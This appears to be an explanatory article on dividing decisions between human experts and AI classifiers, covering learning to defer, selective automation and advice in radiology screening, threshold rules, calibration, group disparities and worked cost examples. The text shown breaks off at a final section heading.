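# Dividing Decisions Between Experts and AI in High-Stakes Work: How Separation of Responsibilities Operates and Why It Can Fail

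## Two ways of dividing cases between an expert and a machine

Separation of responsibilities divides decisions between human experts and AI systems so that exactly one of them decides each case. A hospital might let software clear the chest X-rays that look normal and send the others to a radiologist. A social network might let software handle most messages and send the doubtful ones to a moderator. In 2024, four computer scientists from Trento and Pisa argued that this arrangement is inadequate for high-stakes work because it weakens human oversight and leaves experts without help on the hardest decisions. How far they are right depends a good deal on the type of arrangement, since the description fits two rather different ones.

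In European breast cancer screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, according to ecancer, a cancer news service. In a trial that enrolled 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024, software scored every mammogram for the risk of cancer. Those with a low score counted as normal without a radiologist opening them, and two radiologists read the rest. The trial's abstract, reproduced by the Institut national du cancer in France, calls this "partially autonomous" screening. Radiologists still had to read 36% of the mammograms, according to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* by ScreenPoint Medical, the company behind the software. Standard double reading of all the mammograms continued in parallel, so no woman's result depended on the software alone.

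The same idea is already a product for chest X-rays. Fischer (2022), in *Oxipit scores CE Mark for first autonomous AI application, ChestLink*, reported that the Lithuanian company Oxipit had won European approval for software that writes final reports, without a radiologist, on X-rays it scores with high confidence as free of abnormalities. A radiologist reads all other X-rays, as before.

### The parts of the setup

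Write $x$ for a case, say one X-ray. A *predictor* $f$ turns the case into a decision $f(x)$, such as "normal". A *deferral policy* $d$ assigns the case to the machine or to the human, and so splits all possible cases into a machine set $M$ and a human set $H$. Every case falls into one of the two sets and none falls into both. If $h(x)$ is what the expert would decide, the final decision is

$$y(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \in M \\ h(x) & \text{if } x \in H \end{cases}$$

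The cases in $M$ are the *kept* cases. The machine *abstains* on the cases in $H$, meaning it gives no decision, and these are the *deferred* cases. *Coverage* is the share of all cases that the machine keeps, which was about 64% in the mammography trial.

The simplest policies give each case a confidence score and let the machine decide those above a threshold, though there are better ways to choose. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) sets up document processing this way, with an "auto-accept set" above the threshold and a "review set" below it. Its formula for the total cost of a threshold includes an easily forgotten term for the errors that remain after a person has reviewed a document. Deferring a case moves the risk of error to the reviewer, who also makes mistakes.

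Coverage measures how much work the machine takes over, but not how often it makes mistakes. Medicine has two measures for that. *Sensitivity* is the share of actual positives, such as cancers, that a test finds, and the *false negative rate* is the share it misses. Oxipit gives figures from a Finnish study of its own software, ChestLink. The researchers ran it on 9,579 X-rays from primary care, of which 4,644 were normal according to a consensus reading by radiologists. Sensitivity was 99.8%, so the false negative rate was 0.2%. The *specificity*, the share of normal X-rays that the software recognised as normal, was 36.4%. At these rates, the software would have cleared roughly 1,690 normal X-rays correctly and about ten abnormal ones by mistake, for a coverage of some 18%. Those ten are 0.2% of the abnormal X-rays but about 0.6% of the X-rays cleared, and a patient whose X-ray the software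 has cleared would presumably care more about the second number.

Coverage also depends on the mix of patients. At four hospitals in the Copenhagen region, the same software identified 120 of 429 normal X-rays as normal, or only 7.8% of all exams, according to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site. A little over a quarter of the X-rays there were normal, compared with nearly half in the Finnish study, so a smaller share could be cleared.

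### Selective automation and selective advice

In the strict form, *selective automation*, the machine decides the cases it keeps, and no expert looks at them. ChestLink works this way. In a looser form, *selective advice*, the expert decides every case, and the machine gives advice on only some of them. Both forms have a deferral policy and a machine that can abstain, so a paper on algorithms may not need to distinguish them, but the difference is large for the patient.

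A woman with a persistent cough has a chest X-ray showing a faint shadow, half hidden behind a rib, that could be a small tumour. The software might score the image as very likely normal, or give it an uncertain score in the middle of the range. The table compares the two selective forms with the two unselective ones, full automation and advice on every case.

| Arrangement | Score: very likely normal | Score: doubtful |
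|---|---|---|
| Full automation | The software issues a normal report. No radiologist opens the image. | The software still issues a report, on whichever side of the line the score falls. |
| Selective automation | The software issues a normal report. No radiologist opens the image. | A radiologist opens the image, sees no score and decides. |
| Selective advice | A radiologist opens the image, sees the score and decides. | A radiologist opens the image, sees a notice that the software is withholding its score, and decides. |
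| Advice on every case | A radiologist opens the image, sees the score and decides. | A radiologist opens the image, sees the doubtful score and decides. |

When the software's score is doubtful, the radiologist's position is nearly the same under selective automation and selective advice, because in both she has the image and her own judgement. When the software is confident but wrong, nobody sees the shadow under selective automation, whereas selective advice gives the radiologist a chance to catch it, although the software's advice also gives her a reason to stop looking.

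In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested selective advice by giving 259 clinicians written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. A model scored three common causes, pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, from 0 to 100. One group of clinicians saw all the scores, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of some of them. A clinician in the second group could therefore get advice on pneumonia but not on heart failure for the same patient. The clinicians chose the treatment in every case.

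The terms used for the two forms often don't distinguish them. Jabbour and colleagues also call their design "AI deferral", but "deferral" can also refer to systems in which the machine alone decides the cases it doesn't defer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) uses "selective automation" for a rule that takes the AI's answer when its two highest probabilities are far apart and the participant's answer otherwise. Its discussion section adds that people keep the final say in many settings and may only use the probabilities to decide which recommendations to check more closely, which would be a kind of advice.

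Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, have a cleaner scheme, which they built for an experiment on fact-checking. They treat it as one choice whether the machine decides any cases alone, and as another whether the expert sees the machine's assessment on the cases she decides. Two yes-or-no choices give four designs:

- the machine decides some cases, and the expert gets the rest without any assessment;
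- the machine decides some cases, and the expert gets the rest together with the assessment;
- the expert decides everything and sees the assessment each time;
- the expert decides everything unaided.

The first design is separation of responsibilities in its pure form. The mammography trial fits the second, because the radiologists read the deferred mammograms with AI support. Selective advice falls between the last two designs, because the expert decides every case but sees the AI's assessment for only some of them.

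Triage can also save work without letting the machine decide any case. In a Swedish trial of over 100,000 women, described by ecancer, software sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk mammograms to two. This eliminated some second readings, but a radiologist still saw every image.

### The critique and its older targets

The design is much older than the critique. In *AI, Meet Human*, a survey of systems that combine human and machine decisions, Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024) trace it to classifiers with a *reject option*, which can decline to classify a case for a fixed penalty. *Learning to defer* extends this by accounting for how well the expert does on each kind of case. Punzi and colleagues group both under "learning to abstain", where either the machine or the expert decides each case alone, and contrast them with "human overseeing", where the machine predicts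 and a person then accepts or rejects the prediction. *Algorithmic triage* and *learning to complement* are other names for much the same design. A similar model in radiology is the "case allocation model", part of a framework by Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol that the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) has publicised. In this model, AI manages some cases entirely, a radiologist manages others, and the two handle the rest together.

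The objection to dividing cases this way first appeared in August 2023 in a short preprint, *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models* (Banerjee, Teso and Passerini, 2023). It criticized learning to defer and named triage and learning to complement as designs that "follow a similar pattern". The phrase "separation of responsibilities" first appeared a month later, in the version that Banerjee, Teso and Passerini wrote for a workshop in Turin, as the name for the principle of routing each input to exactly one agent. The full paper, *Learning To Guide Human Decision Makers With Vision-Language Models* (Banerjee, Teso and colleagues, 2024), followed in March 2024 with Burcu Sayin as a fourth author. It now called the setup "inadequate for high-stakes scenarios".

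Banerjee and colleagues raise two objections. The first concerns the cases that the machine handles. People are prone to *anchoring*, which means staying too close to the first answer they see, so the expert may come to rely on the machine's decisions even when these are poor. Human oversight, the ability of a person to notice, understand and correct what a machine decides, is then missing in practice, at a time when regulators increasingly demand it. The second objection is that the expert gets no help with the deferred cases, which are typically the hardest. Banerjee and colleagues propose instead that the machine provide guidance on every case, describing what matters in it, and that the human make every decision.

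The charges are based on the aims that Banerjee and colleagues set for a human-machine team in the 2023 preprint, which are better decisions and less mental effort, without loss of control. "Better decisions" can mean several things. *Complementarity* means that the expert and the machine together do better on average than either would alone. *Synergy* means that they combine their information about the same case to improve the individual decision. *Reliability* concerns whether people can trust the resulting decisions, and the charge about lost oversight is mainly about this.

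An invented example shows the difference between complementarity and synergy. Suppose that half of all cases are easy and half are hard. The machine is right on 95% of the easy cases and 60% of the hard ones, and the expert on 90% and 80%. Alone, the machine is right 77.5% of the time and the expert 85%. If the machine takes the easy cases and the expert the hard ones, overall accuracy rises to 87.5%. This is complementarity, but no single decision is better than what one of the two would have reached alone. The expert still gets one in five hard cases wrong. With synergy, she would make fewer of these errors because she could draw on something the machine had picked up in the same image. A system that sends each case to one agent, without any input from the other, cannot achieve this. *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance* (Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues, 2026), a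 later paper from the same group, puts this point first: separation leaves little room for joint work on the same case.

The first charge is harder to pin down because it applies only if an expert sees what the machine has decided. The workshop version defines the setup as one in which each case goes to a single agent, but its drawing shows a person responding "I trust you" to the machine's decision on a case it kept. Experts see such decisions routinely under selective advice. Under selective automation, this happens only if someone checks the kept cases anyway, perhaps as the supervisor of the whole system. Assessing the charge requires different evidence under each reading.

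### Between too much work and too little trust

The charges matter more because hospitals look increasingly unable to do without the machines in radiology. According to Keen, Nancy Pham, a radiologist at Stanford, told the 2025 RSNA meeting that imaging volume is growing faster than the supply of radiologists. Oxipit made the same case for ChestLink in 2022, and Fischer reported that the company expected the software to automate 15% to 40% of daily reporting, depending on the institution. The Finnish figures are near the bottom of that range and the Copenhagen figures are well below it. Even so, automating one X-ray in ten gives radiologists more time for the rest, and the hope is that they will spend it on patients who need a closer look. Content moderation has a similar problem on a larger scale. Punzi and colleagues observe that people are usually the bottleneck in such systems and cannot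 check every prediction.

Giving the machine every case would solve the problem of volume, but few people in these fields want to do that. Errors have serious consequences, and Banerjee and colleagues add that many of the decisions need judgement about context, which statistical prediction does not supply. For example, a moderator may know that an ugly message quotes last night's television, while the software has only the message. There are also ethical and legal objections. Banerjee and colleagues note that the law sometimes forbids full automation, citing a Canadian directive on automated decisions and the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act. Dividing the cases is a compromise between these pressures, and how well it works depends heavily on the rule used to divide them.

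## How the machine chooses which cases to keep

The machine is supposed to keep the easy cases, but "easy" can mean several things. Banerjee and colleagues describe the machine's share as inputs that are "low-risk" or that the machine can address "with confidence". Those are different properties, and learning to defer relies on yet another. A case can be easy in the sense of

- *little harm if wrong*: a mistake would cost the patient little, whoever made it;
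- *high machine confidence*: the machine gives its own decision a high probability of being right;
- *machine better than expert*: the machine is more likely to be right than the person who would otherwise decide.

A model can be better than an expert at judging a case even when the model is unsure and a mistake could do serious harm. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The model does badly on the form without pigment, but the doctor does even worse, so Madras and colleagues would let the model decide, even though it is unsure and a missed melanoma can be fatal. An ordinary wart could be the reverse. If the model has a 97% chance of recognising it and a dermatologist has a 99% chance, the dermatologist is better at it, even though the wart is low-risk and the model is confident.

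Confidence is the easiest of the three criteria to measure, since most models already produce a score with every prediction. Accounting for harm requires someone to assign a value to each kind of error, and comparing the machine with the expert requires data on how well the expert performs.

### Thresholds on confidence

The classic rule comes from pattern recognition. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow worked out when a machine should refuse to classify an input. Let a wrong decision cost 1, a right one 0, and a refusal some fixed amount $c$ in between. Write $p_f(x)$ for the probability that the machine's decision on case $x$ is right. Deciding then costs $1 - p_f(x)$ on average and refusing costs $c$, so the machine should decide whenever

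$$p_f(x) \ge 1 - c.$$

If a refusal costs 0.05, for example, the machine decides every case on which it has at least a 95% chance of being right.

Chow also showed that, if the machine's probabilities are correct, the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates at different thresholds. Suppose a hospital lowers its threshold from 0.95 to 0.94 and coverage grows by ten percentage points. Each newly kept case has a 5% to 6% chance of being wrong, so the error rate across all cases rises by 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points. The hospital can add up such steps from zero coverage to get the total error rate without checking any answers.

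Few hospitals could name a price for a refusal. *Selective classification* replaces the price with a quota. The machine must keep at least a share $C$ of all cases, and the aim is to make as few errors as possible on those it keeps:

$$\text{minimise } P\big(f(x) \text{ is wrong} \mid x \in M\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(x \in M) \ge C.$$

Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues credit this approach to Geifman and El-Yaniv in *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, the 2026 journal version of their survey. They note that the approach is theoretically equivalent to setting a penalty for each refusal. It is easier to use in practice because a manager who doesn't know what penalty to set usually knows how many X-rays the radiologists can read in a day.

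Setting the threshold takes *held-out data*, which are cases with known answers that played no part in training:

1. Run the model on the held-out cases and record its confidence in each decision.
2. Sort the cases from most to least confident.
3. Go down the list until it covers the target share. The confidence at that point is the threshold.
4. Count the errors among the cases above it.

With 1,000 held-out X-rays and a target coverage of 40%, the threshold is the 400th-highest confidence score. If the model got 4 of those 400 X-rays wrong, its error rate on kept cases is 1%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.3% and 2.5%. Repeating the count for every possible threshold produces a curve of accuracy against coverage, which is the usual way to compare selective classifiers. Users can instead set a limit on the error rate, keep cases in order of confidence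 for as long as the rate stays under that limit, and accept whatever coverage results. High-stakes users would probably prefer this version, because they will have to answer for the error rate.

For a yes-or-no question, Madras and colleagues describe a rule with two thresholds on a single score. The machine answers "no" below the lower threshold and "yes" above the upper one, and it defers everything in between. ChestLink only clears normal X-rays, so it decides cases at one end of such a scale.

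Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, set two thresholds for software that looks for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. They tried pairs of thresholds on a grid to find the highest joint accuracy of human and machine, under a cap on the share of photographs deferred to humans. Because they had volunteers' answers for the same photographs, the search took account of how good people were at the task, which a threshold on confidence alone does not. On the tuning data, the machine alone was right 97.2% of the time and a single volunteer 96.1%. Both were wrong on 0.6% of the photographs, so choosing correctly between them every time would have given 99.4%. They chose to defer 1% of the photographs.

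### Comparing the machine with the expert

Chow's rule has the same price for every refusal, as if it made no difference who took over. Learning to defer replaces the fixed price with the expert's own chance of error. Write $p_h(x)$ for the probability that the expert would decide case $x$ correctly, and $a$ for the cost of asking her. Keeping the case costs $1 - p_f(x)$ on average and deferring it costs $1 - p_h(x) + a$. The machine should therefore defer when

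$$p_h(x) - a > p_f(x).$$

In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proved that when asking the expert has no cost, errors are minimized by giving each case to the expert or the machine, whichever is more likely to get it right. They added that the analysis can easily include a cost of asking.

Madras and colleagues had already shown that the older rule is a special case in which the expert is equally good at everything. If she is always 98% likely to be right and the penalty for asking her is 0.03, the machine should defer whenever its own chance of being right is below 0.95. A hospital that sets a fixed threshold in effect assumes that its expert is equally accurate on all cases.

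The table compares the rules on three invented cases. The first two columns of numbers give each agent's chance of being right, and the other columns show who decides. The bottom row gives the average chance of a right decision if the three cases are equally common.

| Case | Machine | Expert | Threshold of 0.95 | Learning to defer, no cost | Learning to defer, cost of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
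| A | 0.97 | 0.99 | machine | expert | machine |
| B | 0.70 | 0.60 | expert | machine | machine |
| C | 0.90 | 0.95 | expert | expert | expert |
| Average | 0.857 | 0.847 | 0.840 | 0.880 | 0.873 |

The threshold gives B to the agent who is worse at it. With this rule, the team is right 84% of the time, worse than either the machine or the expert alone. With learning to defer and no penalty for deferring, the machine still keeps one in three cases, but the team is right 88% of the time. With a penalty of 0.03 per deferred case, the machine also keeps A, because the expert's advantage of two percentage points is smaller than the penalty. This penalty means the hospital accepts up to three extra errors for every hundred readings it saves the expert.

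How much the choice of rule matters depends on whether the same cases are hard for both the expert and the machine. If the expert were right on 80% of cases like B instead of 60%, the threshold rule would come within one percentage point of the best possible division.

The machine keeps B even though it will get such a case wrong three times in ten, and under selective automation nobody will look at the case again. If the only choice is between the machine and the expert, this is correct, because the expert would do worse. A doctor who knew that both were this unreliable would order another test, but the rule can only assign the case to one of them and has no way to flag that neither can handle it.

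The simple rule also leaves out harm. To include it, one could multiply the expert's advantage by a weight $w$ for how bad a mistake on the case would be, and defer when $w\,(p_h(x) - p_f(x)) > a$. If a mistake on A were ten times as bad as usual, the expert's two points would count as twenty, enough to exceed $a$ and send A to her. Mozannar and Sontag's general formulation allows for weights like these, but most of their analysis counts all errors equally. That is a big simplification in a screening programme, where a missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary second look.

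Learning to defer can reach a target coverage by sorting the held-out cases by the expert's advantage, $p_h(x) - p_f(x)$, and deferring those with the largest advantage first until her capacity is used up. Punzi and colleagues describe a method by Raghu and colleagues that does this.

### Training the predictor and the policy

The straightforward way to estimate the expert's chance of being right is *staged* training. Developers first train the predictor on cases with known answers. They then mark which of the expert's past decisions were right and train a second model to predict from the image whether she will be right. The policy compares the two estimates. The second model's prediction is difficult, as Mozannar and Sontag point out, because the expert may know things that aren't in the image, such as the patient's history.

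Staged training also teaches the predictor to handle all cases, even though it will decide only some of them. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this problem with a large and a small group of patients and an expert who is always right about the large one. If the predictor can only draw a straight line between sick and healthy, and no single line suits both groups, training on everyone may produce a line that fits neither. It would be better to fit the line to the small group alone and leave the large one to the expert.

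*Joint* training makes this possible. Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more answer that the model can give. For each case, the model spreads a total weight of 1 over the possible labels and the option to defer. If $q_{\text{true}}$ is the weight on the correct label and $q_d$ the weight on deferring, training minimises the sum over all cases of

$$-\log q_{\text{true}} - \mathbb{1}[\text{expert right}] \, \log q_d .$$

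The first term gets smaller as the model puts more weight on the correct label. The second applies only when the expert got the case right, and it gets smaller as the model puts more weight on deferring. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the weights become proportional to the true probabilities. In case C, assuming there are only two labels, the machine's probabilities are 0.90 and 0.10 and the expert's chance of being right is 0.95. Dividing each number by their sum, 1.95, gives weights of 0.46, 0.05 and 0.49. Deferring has the largest weight, so the case goes to the expert, as the optimal rule requires.

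The word "consistent" in the title of Mozannar and Sontag's paper refers to that match, which some training objectives lack. When they trained a model on small photographs of ten kinds of object, using their own version of Madras and colleagues' objective, it learned never to defer. The predictor's loss shrank towards zero during training while the expert's stayed the same, so the objective never favoured deferring.

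Joint training generally did better than staged training in the experiments, but not always. On 200 simulated datasets with two groups, the joint method beat the staged one by an average of 6.4 percentage points, but only when the predictor ignored every training case the expert had got right. With other settings, the two methods tied. On the object photographs, with 2,000 training images and an expert who knew half the categories, joint training reached 70.1%, compared with 62.3% for staged training. On tweets, where the task was to detect hate speech and offensive language, the difference was about half a point.

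Another test used photographs that crowd workers had labelled, and simulated an average worker who was right 95.2% of the time. The jointly trained team was right on 96.3% of the photographs, and its machine kept 52% of them. The staged team was right on 95.1%, no better than the worker alone, but its machine kept 79%, and some employers would accept that result for the labour it saves. All these tests used simulated experts, so the results are evidence about the algorithms but only weak evidence of how well a radiologist would handle the deferred cases.

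Joint training needs the expert's decisions on the training cases, and these are expensive. Punzi and colleagues report a finding by Charusaie and colleagues that staged training does better than joint training when the expert has labelled only a small part of the data, because the predictor can still learn from the rest. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 method that handles missing expert labels and controls how the workload is distributed.

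A predictor that learns to leave certain cases to the expert may, as a side effect, be poor at predicting those cases. If so, showing her its predictions would do little to address the criticism that experts get no help with deferred cases.

### Confidence that is too high

All of these rules depend on scores that match how often the model is right. A model is *calibrated* if it is right on 90% of the cases it gives a probability of 0.9, 70% of those it gives 0.7, and so on. Many modern neural networks give probabilities that are too high.

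Inaccurate scores affect some rules more than others. A threshold set by coverage works as long as the scores rank the cases correctly, even if every score is too high by a similar amount. Chow's rule requires accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Learning to defer requires accurate estimates of both the machine's and the expert's chances of being right. If the machine estimates its chance on case C at 0.96 when it is really 0.90, it keeps the case, although the expert would have done better. Punzi and colleagues describe a training objective by Verma and Nalisnick that produces more reliable estimates than Mozannar and Sontag's, with competitive accuracy.

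The scores can even rank cases in the wrong order, and raising the threshold can then lower accuracy on the kept cases. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) shows when this cannot happen. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 adds a band of cases, and the new accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracy in that band and the accuracy above it. Raising the threshold therefore never lowers accuracy as long as no band is more accurate than the cases above it. Doku acknowledges that the mathematics is simple, but anyone can use it to check a system on held-out data before switching it on.

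Doku's tests also show how the check can fail. On film ratings, online shopping and hospital records, higher thresholds nearly always helped when the uncertainty came from a lack of data, such as a new user with few ratings. But when the model learned from older film ratings and had to predict later ones, confidence based on the number of past ratings did no better than abstaining at random, and accuracy fell three times as the threshold rose. A long history of ratings produced high confidence about tastes that had since changed. Measuring confidence by the disagreement between several models, or by how recent the ratings were, reduced the three drops in accuracy to one or two. This is one preprint by a single author, and predicting film ratings is very different from reading mammograms, but the same problem could easily occur in a hospital that buys a new scanner or starts treating different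 patients.

Confident mistakes are also likely on unfamiliar inputs. Punzi and colleagues distinguish *ambiguous* cases, which lie close to the boundary between two answers, from *novel* ones, which differ from anything in the training data. A confidence threshold detects ambiguous cases well because the model assigns nearly equal probabilities to the two answers. But a novel case may lie far from the boundary on the wrong side, so the model's wrong answer passes the threshold with high confidence. One remedy is a separate detector that checks only whether the input resembles the training data, whatever the model predicts. Such detectors can be too strict and reject a whole class of legitimate cases because they look unlike the majority.

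### A different hospital or a different year

The error rate among cleared X-rays can change when the software moves to a new hospital, even if its threshold and its ability to recognise disease stay the same. In the Finnish study, where about half of the X-rays were abnormal, about 0.6% of those that ChestLink cleared were mistakes. With the same sensitivity and specificity at a hospital where three quarters are abnormal, it would clear about 910 normal X-rays and 15 abnormal ones out of 10,000, so 1.6% of the cleared X-rays would be mistakes, nearly three times the rate in the study.

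The software's own rates also change in practice, as ChestLink's lower specificity in Copenhagen shows. A threshold that meets its target on one hospital's held-out data may miss it at another hospital, or at the same hospital years later, so each hospital would need to check the threshold against its own recent cases. Research on learning to defer has begun to address conditions that change over time. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* cites 2026 work on this problem and 2025 methods for protecting the policy from manipulated inputs.

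The data on the expert can also become outdated, or be wrong from the start. They usually come from people who worked without the machine, and Bondi and colleagues criticise earlier research for assuming that people decide the same way when they work with one. One study they discuss used historical decisions for its evaluation. In another, crowd workers labelled the cases without knowing what the model had predicted or whether it had deferred. Bondi and colleagues also tuned their thresholds on historical labels, but they then tested the assumption in an experiment and found that it did not hold.

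A small change in the expert's accuracy can make the policy wrong. With a cost of 0.03, the machine defers case C because the expert's 0.95 chance of being right, less the cost, is just above its own 0.90. If she is right only 92% of the time under new conditions, the machine should keep the case. There is good reason to expect such changes, because a policy that clears the normal X-rays leaves her with a set in which disease is far more common than she was used to. Some newer policies are designed to adapt as the expert changes, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with experts who vary while the system is running.

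The policy may also have learned from people who decide differently from the expert who receives its cases. Madras and colleagues suggest that data from many decision makers could stand in for data from a particular one, since people share common tendencies. The resulting policy may be good enough for an average radiologist, but perhaps not for the one on duty.

### Unequal errors across groups

A high average accuracy on the kept cases can hide a group of patients for whom the machine is often wrong. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied this on five datasets. One contained 156,848 chest X-rays, and the task was to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then often misses the fluid in patients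 without a tube, who may not have been diagnosed or treated yet.

One might hope that the model would at least be unsure about such patients and defer them. Instead, Jones and colleagues found many confident errors in the group with the lowest accuracy. On all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the model abstained more often. For the worst group, the results varied:

- In a task about hair colour in photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model abstained more.
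- On the chest X-rays and two other datasets, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell.
- In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, halving coverage raised accuracy in the worst group from 65% to 75%, but in the next-worst group from 77% to 95%.

The effect of a threshold depends on how the model's confidence is distributed. Jones and colleagues define the *margin* of a prediction as its confidence if the prediction is right, and the negative of its confidence if it is wrong. A threshold removes the cases with margins close to zero. Suppose that the margins for 95% of patients follow a bell curve centred on 1, with a standard deviation of 1. For the other 5%, the curve has the same shape but is centred on −0.5, because the model has learned a shortcut that often fails for them. Without a threshold, the model is right on 84% of the large group and 31% of the small one, or 81%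 overall. With a threshold of 1, accuracy on the remaining cases rises to 96% for the large group and 93% overall, but falls to 18% for the small group. The threshold removes most of the small group's correct predictions, because the model had low confidence in them, and keeps most of the confident mistakes. Someone who saw only the overall figure would conclude that the threshold had made the system much safer.

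Jones and colleagues also compared their models with a hypothetical one that made the same number of correct and incorrect predictions as the real models but abstained without regard to group. The real models were substantially less accurate than the hypothetical one on the worst-off group, so abstention was adding to the inequality. Training the models to be about equally accurate on every group before any abstention largely solved the problem, and abstaining more then improved accuracy in each group. This training requires someone to record which group each case belongs to, and nobody would know which groups to record if the model relied on an undiscovered shortcut like the chest tube.

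Adding an expert can reduce discrimination or increase it. In an experiment with tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured discrimination as the difference in false-alarm rates between tweets in African-American English and other tweets. The classifier alone had a gap of 0.226, and a simulated fair expert had a gap of 0.03. Combining them through staged training produced a gap of 0.449, about twice the classifier's. When they replaced the fair expert with one who made more mistakes on the other tweets and had a gap of 0.084, the team's gap was only 0.151. A hospital that checks its software and its staff separately could therefore miss a bias that appears only once a policy divides the cases between them. To address this, Madras and colleagues add a training penalty for unequal error rates in the final decisions, whether the machine or the expert makes them.

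## What dividing the cases can gain

The argument for dividing cases has three premises:

1. The machine makes few enough mistakes on the cases it keeps.
2. The expert does at least as well on the deferred cases as she did when she read everything.
3. The time she saves is worth having.

Dividing the cases can work even if the machine is worse than the expert on average, as long as there is a group of cases in which it rarely makes mistakes. In screening that group can be very large, because almost everyone who comes is healthy. The machine doesn't have to be perfect either, because a fair test compares the divided workflow with current practice, which is also imperfect. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) reports 7,789 breast cancers in the records of the Norwegian programme, where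 two radiologists read every mammogram. Screening had found 5,977 of them. The other 1,812, nearly a quarter, were found in the two years after a screening that had not detected them.

Banerjee and colleagues' objection about lost oversight concerns the first premise, and their other objection, about missing help, concerns the second.

### An example with 10,000 scans

Suppose 10,000 women have a mammogram and 100 of them have cancer. A radiologist who reads every scan finds 85% of the cancers and raises a false alarm on 5% of the healthy women. She therefore finds 85 cancers and raises 495 false alarms.

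Now a machine clears 6,000 of the scans, 3 of which show cancer. The radiologist reads the other 4,000, of which 97 show cancer and 3,903 are from healthy women. If she is as accurate as before, she finds 85% of the 97 cancers, or about 82, and raises about 195 false alarms. The table also shows the results if her sensitivity on the deferred scans changes.

| Workflow | Scans she reads | Cancers found | False alarms |
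|---|---|---|---|
| She reads everything, sensitivity 85% | 10,000 | 85 | 495 |
| Divided, sensitivity 80% | 4,000 | 78 | 195 |
| Divided, sensitivity 85% | 4,000 | 82 | 195 |
| Divided, sensitivity 87.6% | 4,000 | 85 | 195 |

If the radiologists' skill doesn't change, the division detects two or three fewer cancers but avoids 6,000 readings and 300 false alarms. A programme short of radiologists already makes trades of this kind when it decides how often to invite women and how many radiologists should read each scan, though some people would refuse this one on principle.

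To find as many cancers as before, the radiologist must become slightly better. If $s$ is her sensitivity when she reads everything and $q$ is the share of all cancers that the machine clears by mistake, the sensitivity she needs on the deferred scans is

$$s' = \frac{s}{1-q}.$$

Here the required sensitivity is 0.85 divided by 0.97, or 87.6%. The formula doesn't include the number of healthy scans, so the machine can take over much of the work without raising the requirement, as long as it clears few cancers. But if it clears more than 15% of the cancers, the required sensitivity exceeds 100%, and no improvement by the radiologist can make up the loss.

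The required increase of 2.6 percentage points seems small. If the radiologist spent as many hours as before on the 4,000 remaining scans, she could give each of them two and a half times as long. But her sensitivity could also fall. In the row for 80%, the divided workflow finds about seven fewer cancers than unaided reading. Fewer than three of the seven are due to the machine's mistakes, and the rest to the radiologist's decline. In this example the second premise matters more than the first, although public discussion of such systems tends to focus on the machine's errors.

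The example assumes that there is one reader, that every scan takes the same time, and that every cancer counts the same, whether it is aggressive or would never have caused harm. It also assumes that the machine's error rate is known exactly, but a hospital that found 3 cancers among 6,000 cleared scans could conclude only that the long-run rate was between about one and nine per 6,000. Two further assumptions directly affect the results. The radiologist would have found the three cancers that the machine cleared at the same 85% rate as any others, and she would raise false alarms equally often on the healthy scans that the machine clears and on those it defers.

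Real data suggest that both of these are wrong. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar calculation for Mirai, an open-source model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer. It used 114,229 mammograms from the University of California, San Francisco, 864 of which were followed by a cancer diagnosis within a year. Radiologists had read every mammogram, so the records include their assessments of the ones Mirai would have cleared.

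At the lower of two thresholds, Mirai would have cleared 36% of the mammograms, including 49 with cancer. The radiologists had found 30 of those 49, or 61%, compared with 84% of the other cancers. Some of the cancers Mirai would have cleared were thus ones that people also tend to miss, so leaving such scans unread would lose fewer detections than the invented example suggests. But clearing 36% of the scans would have removed only 27% of the false alarms, because radiologists had recalled 6% of the healthy women whom Mirai would have cleared, compared with 9% of the healthy women whose scans it would have left for them to read.

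To make up for the 30 lost cancers, the radiologists would have had to catch 30 of the 129 cancers they had missed in the remaining scans. That would have raised the share of cancers they found there from 84% to 88%, which is close to the requirement in the example. Bernstein and colleagues assume for illustration that radiologists would catch 30% of those 129, in which case the division causes no net increase in missed cancers, but they stress that nobody knows the true figure. If it were 10%, about 17 more women would have a missed cancer.

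The higher threshold would have cleared 75% of the mammograms, including 223 with cancer, of which radiologists had found 141. Assuming the same 30%, the net loss is 121 detected cancers. Even radiologists who missed nothing in the remaining scans would have found 75 fewer cancers than the original readers. That threshold gives the best balance of sensitivity and specificity by a standard statistical measure, so a developer might well choose it by default.

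### When advice doesn't help

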